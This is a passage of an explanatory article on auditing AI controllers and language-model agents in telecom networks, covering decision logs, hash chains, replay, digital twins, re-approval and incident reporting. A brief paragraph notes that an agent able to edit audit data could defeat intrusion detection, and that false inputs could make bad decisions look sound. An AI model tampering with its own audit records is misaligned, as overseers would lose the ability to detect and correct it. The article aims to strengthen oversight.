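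The auditor can check that 340 + 60 + 140 = 540. The auditor would miss the controller's attempt to exceed the cap if the log held only the executed action, and would miss the lost connection if the log ended with the base station's confirmation.

The log also needs an entry when the controller does nothing, because leaving a cell asleep as traffic rises can do as much harm as switching it off. At 2 kilobytes per entry, an rApp that makes 480,000 decisions a day would produce about 1 gigabyte of logs daily, which is cheap to store. A thousand xApps that each act every 100 milliseconds would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day.

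Sharma's framework would log even the low-risk actions that it lets through unchecked. To save space on the faster loops, an operator could keep full entries for every blocked or altered action and a random 1 per cent of the rest. But if the runtime check wrongly passed a harmful action, there would be only a 1 in 100 chance of having a full entry for it. Operators also have to decide how long to keep entries. The EU AI Act's minimum of six months for high-risk systems is too short to compare a controller's behaviour in a seaside town from one August to the next.

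For a language-model agent, the recorded inputs include its instructions, the result of each tool call and the text of any web page it read, since the page may later change. Bilal and colleagues call the record of an agent's tool use an evidence trace, and ask whether it is enough to justify the proposed change. They also tie audit requirements to the agent's authority, so an agent that can change configurations would have to leave stronger evidence than one that can only read alarms.

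### Why a log is not a reconstruction

According to TelecomTV, TM Forum's Guy Lupo warns that logs may not be enough, because operators need to be able to reconstruct a decision as well as know that something happened. The entry above records that the controller put cell 12 to sleep, but not why it chose that cell or whether leaving the cell on would have been better for customers.

An auditor may know which version of the policy made a decision but be unable to rerun it, because the supplier has deleted the file or the controller has kept learning since. Even a saved policy can give a different answer on another computer. One of Liang and colleagues' designs uses a threshold of 0.5, so a result of 0.5001 on the original hardware might come out as 0.4999 on the auditor's, which would reverse the decision. Language-model agents are harder to reproduce because they often choose words partly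 at random and because a supplier can withdraw the model.

Records of the controller's inputs may also be missing. Liang and colleagues' controllers used the position and data rate of every user. An operator has good privacy reasons not to keep such data, and might store 15-minute averages of each cell's load instead. An average of 38 per cent could hide a brief load of 45 per cent, at which the rule did not allow the cell to sleep.

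A language model's written explanation of its choice can help auditors, but it can leave out what influenced that choice. TM Forum describes a fault-management system at the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison that uses step-by-step reasoning to help people inspect its decisions. Indosat reports a 19 per cent fall in incidents. TM Forum's account doesn't compare this with similar areas that lacked the system, so it doesn't show how much of the fall the system caused.

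This problem affects even a complete log. If Y is the number of failed calls on a given night, then

effect of sleep = Y(cell asleep) − Y(cell on)

and the operator can only ever observe one of the two numbers. It can estimate the average effect by leaving a random half of the eligible cells on each night. Suppose 0.5 per cent of calls fail when the cells stay on and 0.6 per cent when they sleep. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the operator would need about 86,000 calls in each group. With 40 cells that each handle 50 calls a night, this would take 86 nights. Even then, nobody could say whether one particular call would have connected.

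### Protecting the record

When liability depends on who set a threshold, both the supplier and the operator may have a reason to alter the record. Software can make this detectable by chaining the entries together:

Hₜ = hash(Hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

A hash is a short digital fingerprint of some data. Each log entry's hash covers that entry and the previous hash, so changing one entry changes every hash after it. If the operator sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, nobody can secretly rewrite entries older than that hash.

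The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. An auditor should therefore compare the log with a separate source, such as the base stations' own records of when each cell was on. If cell 12 went off at 2:15 and the log has no entry for it, the log is incomplete.

The controller should not be able to edit or delete log entries, which matters most for an agent with broad access to tools. At a TM Forum hackathon in October, some teams built intrusion detection for AI agents that searches the infrastructure's audit data for suspicious activity. An agent that could change that data could defeat the detection. An attacker could also feed a controller false load figures, and an intact log would then show a decision that looked correct. Bilal and colleagues list compromised operational evidence as a threat to such agents.

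### Replay and digital twins

An auditor can test a record by running the decision again:

1. Load the archived policy and check its fingerprint.
2. Feed it the saved inputs.
3. Compare its proposed action with the one in the log.
4. Repeat the runtime check with the limits that were in force at the time.

If an auditor reruns the software on the recorded inputs and gets the recorded decision, that is good evidence that the record is complete enough to explain how the software reached it. A different result could mean that someone altered the entry, but it could also come from missing inputs, random choices in the software or different hardware.

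Replay is less useful for comparing an old policy with a new one. If version 5 would have kept cell 12 on at 2:15, the saved measurements from 2:30 no longer apply, because they come from a network in which the cell was asleep. The auditor can compare the two versions' choices at 2:15, but not their choices for the rest of the night.

A digital twin can simulate the rest of the night, but the simulation is only as accurate as the twin's model of the network. For AT&T's 2024 outage, a twin that left out the rush of devices trying to register again would have predicted a much faster recovery. If the supplier also trained the controller on the twin, both may contain the same mistake, such as including a second cell on the mountain road when there is only one.

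Auditors can compare a digital twin's predictions with recorded outcomes. But those records mostly cover actions already taken, so the comparison gives little assurance about actions the controller has never tried.

### When a retrained model needs fresh approval

Even if a reliable runtime check enforces the same limits, a retrained model needs new approval unless the approver accepted the worst that those limits allow. Suppose version 4 usually puts 50 users at risk at once and version 5 usually puts 490. Both stay under the cap of 500, but a typical fault under version 5 would affect almost ten times as many people. Someone who approved the cap after seeing only version 4's results may not have considered this.

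The amount of review can still vary with the change. A reasonable division would be:

| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| Same policy in a new file format | None, if replay gives identical decisions |
| Retrained policy with the same actions, inputs, reward and limits | A colleague reviews the tests and the decisions that differ |
| New action, data source, reward or area, or a higher limit | Reviewers from outside the team |
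| New language model underneath an agent | Reviewers from outside the team |
| Removal of a mast, with no change to the software | Engineers recheck every permitted action that relied on the mast |

Reviewers should look at where two versions of a controller disagree. If the versions make the same choice in 99.9 per cent of 480,000 daily decisions, they still differ 480 times a day. These differences may not matter if they are spread across a city, but they need attention if most of them concern cells in valleys.

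Monitoring should also trigger a review between versions if it finds:

- traffic or other inputs unlike those in the training and tests
- a change in how often the policy chooses each action or comes close to a limit
- an unusual number of actions blocked by the runtime check
- more failed calls in any one area, especially emergency calls

For example, a runtime check might normally block 480 actions a day. If the blocks were independent, the daily count would almost always fall between about 415 and 545. A count of 600 would need an explanation, and so would a count of 50, which might mean the check had stopped working. In practice, a controller's decisions affect each other, so the blocks are not independent and an operator should base the range on its own past records.

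Until someone has reviewed the problem, the operator should return to an earlier approved version or a simple rule.

### How many operators can produce evidence

TM Forum and IBM's Institute for Business Value surveyed 130 AI decision-makers at 130 operators worldwide (TM Forum, 2026). They also held in-depth briefings with operators' AI leaders (TM Forum, *Trust and assurance the key to scaling AI deployments*). About 94 operators (72 per cent) were confident that their AI was trustworthy, and about 18 (14 per cent) could produce evidence for an outsider to review.

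If the 130 were a random sample, the margin of error would put the share with evidence between 8 and 20 per cent. But the published summaries don't explain how TM Forum selected the operators, and respondents reported on their own companies. The figures also cover AI in general, so an operator might have good evidence for a sleep controller and none for a customer chatbot.

Mark Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, writes in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that operators' governance of AI seemed to be roughly keeping pace with deployment, but that they were short of evidence that their AI systems followed the rules. The researchers had expected deployment to outpace governance. One operator's chief AI officer did tell TM Forum that boards were willing to accept almost any risk for a press release about AI.

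### Industry certification or independent audit

In October 2026, TM Forum announced a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification to help close this gap. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes the work with Accenture, a consultancy, as a multi-year collaboration. Ten operators are founders of the scheme, and Amazon Web Services and the software company ServiceNow support it.

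The certification covers policy, people, process and platform controls. Operators must provide evidence of how they apply these controls and how well the controls work. According to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex*, the scheme includes staff training and "AI trust level validations", which operators can use to compare themselves and find gaps. TelecomTV's reports do not define the levels, list the evidence for each, name the founding operators or identify who carries out the assessments, so it is unclear what a given level would show about a sleep controller.

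Under TM Forum's existing scheme for assessing autonomy levels, only evaluators who have completed its training can carry out assessments and submit them for validation. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* reports that thirteen member companies had taken the training, including IBM, which has close partnerships with operators. If the new scheme works the same way, an operator's assessor could come from one of its suppliers.

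Industry assessors probably know radio networks well, and a common scheme makes it easier to compare operators. But such a scheme is less demanding than an independent audit if the companies it assesses help to run it. Accenture's head of responsible AI has joined the board of TM Forum's AI and data programme. TM Forum (2026) announced that the operator Mauritius Telecom co-chairs the group that will write the criteria for a separate certification for running AI models as a service. The responsible AI roadmap from the GSMA (2024), the mobile operators' association, relies on self-assessment.

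ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, allows for more independence. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification* (Gauthier and Leist) reports that Schellman, an accredited outside body, audited IBM's management of its Granite language models. Companies normally pay for their own certification, so the auditor still has an interest in keeping the client. The standard covers policies, practices and safeguards, so an operator could hold the certificate and still have a sleep controller with a dangerous cap.

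Newman argues that attestations from company auditors will not work for autonomous systems, which need continuous monitoring. A yearly visit could easily miss a policy that an operator installed in March and replaced in May. But if the operator runs the monitoring itself, someone else has to check that it works. An auditor could insert known breaches into a test copy of the system. If the monitoring caught all 59 in a representative set, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of such breaches.

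TM Forum's certification could show that an operator keeps proper records and has clear rules on who approves what, but it is less suited to judging whether the limits are adequate. An independent auditor should judge the limits that affect emergency calls. The auditor should have access to coverage maps and call records, and should have no product to sell to the operator.

### Reporting AI incidents across operators

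An audit that finds a fault at one operator helps others with the same controller only if they hear about it. TM Forum's *Telcos need safety checklist for AI* reports that BT's chief researcher, Rob Claxton, suggested telecoms companies look at how aviation classifies incidents. He said businesses could have hundreds of thousands of models, and that some would end up linked together without anyone planning it.

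Several recent proposals come from India. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) argue that AI incidents should be reported under telecoms rules because AI brings new risks to telecoms infrastructure. Agarwal works for India's Department of Telecommunications. This approach is practical where operators already report outages, because a regulator could add questions about AI to an existing form.

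India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre has introduced a voluntary standard for reporting AI incidents in telecoms networks, which Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026) calls a world first. It gives operators a structured way to document incidents and learn from them. Because reporting is voluntary, a lack of reports could mean that controllers are safe or that operators chose not to report incidents.

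*AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposes an Indian incident database covering telecoms and other sectors, with its own governing authority. It could reveal a fault shared by telecoms and power companies, but its staff might not know which details of a radio network matter.

Existing databases are a poor guide to how often network controllers fail. One telecoms entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, *Airtel's AI System Blocks Millions of Online Fraud Attempts Across India* (2025), describes the launch of a fraud filter, which was meant to prevent harm and doesn't control the network. The OECD compiles the monitor from news reports, so a short loss of coverage in one valley probably wouldn't appear in it.

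Outage reports could provide better evidence if they always recorded whether a person or software chose the change that caused the outage. A label such as "configuration error" could describe either an employee's mistake or a controller's action. In the US, the FCC presumes that operators' reports are confidential, so outsiders can't search them for automated causes. The public findings on AT&T and Rogers explain how staff caused those outages, but only because investigators questioned the companies in detail.

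Incident reports would be more useful if they identified the software that made the change, its model version, the limits in force and the result of any runtime check. It would also help if they covered near misses, such as a blocked command to switch off the last cell serving a valley. Other operators could then check whether they use the same version before it makes the same mistake on their networks.
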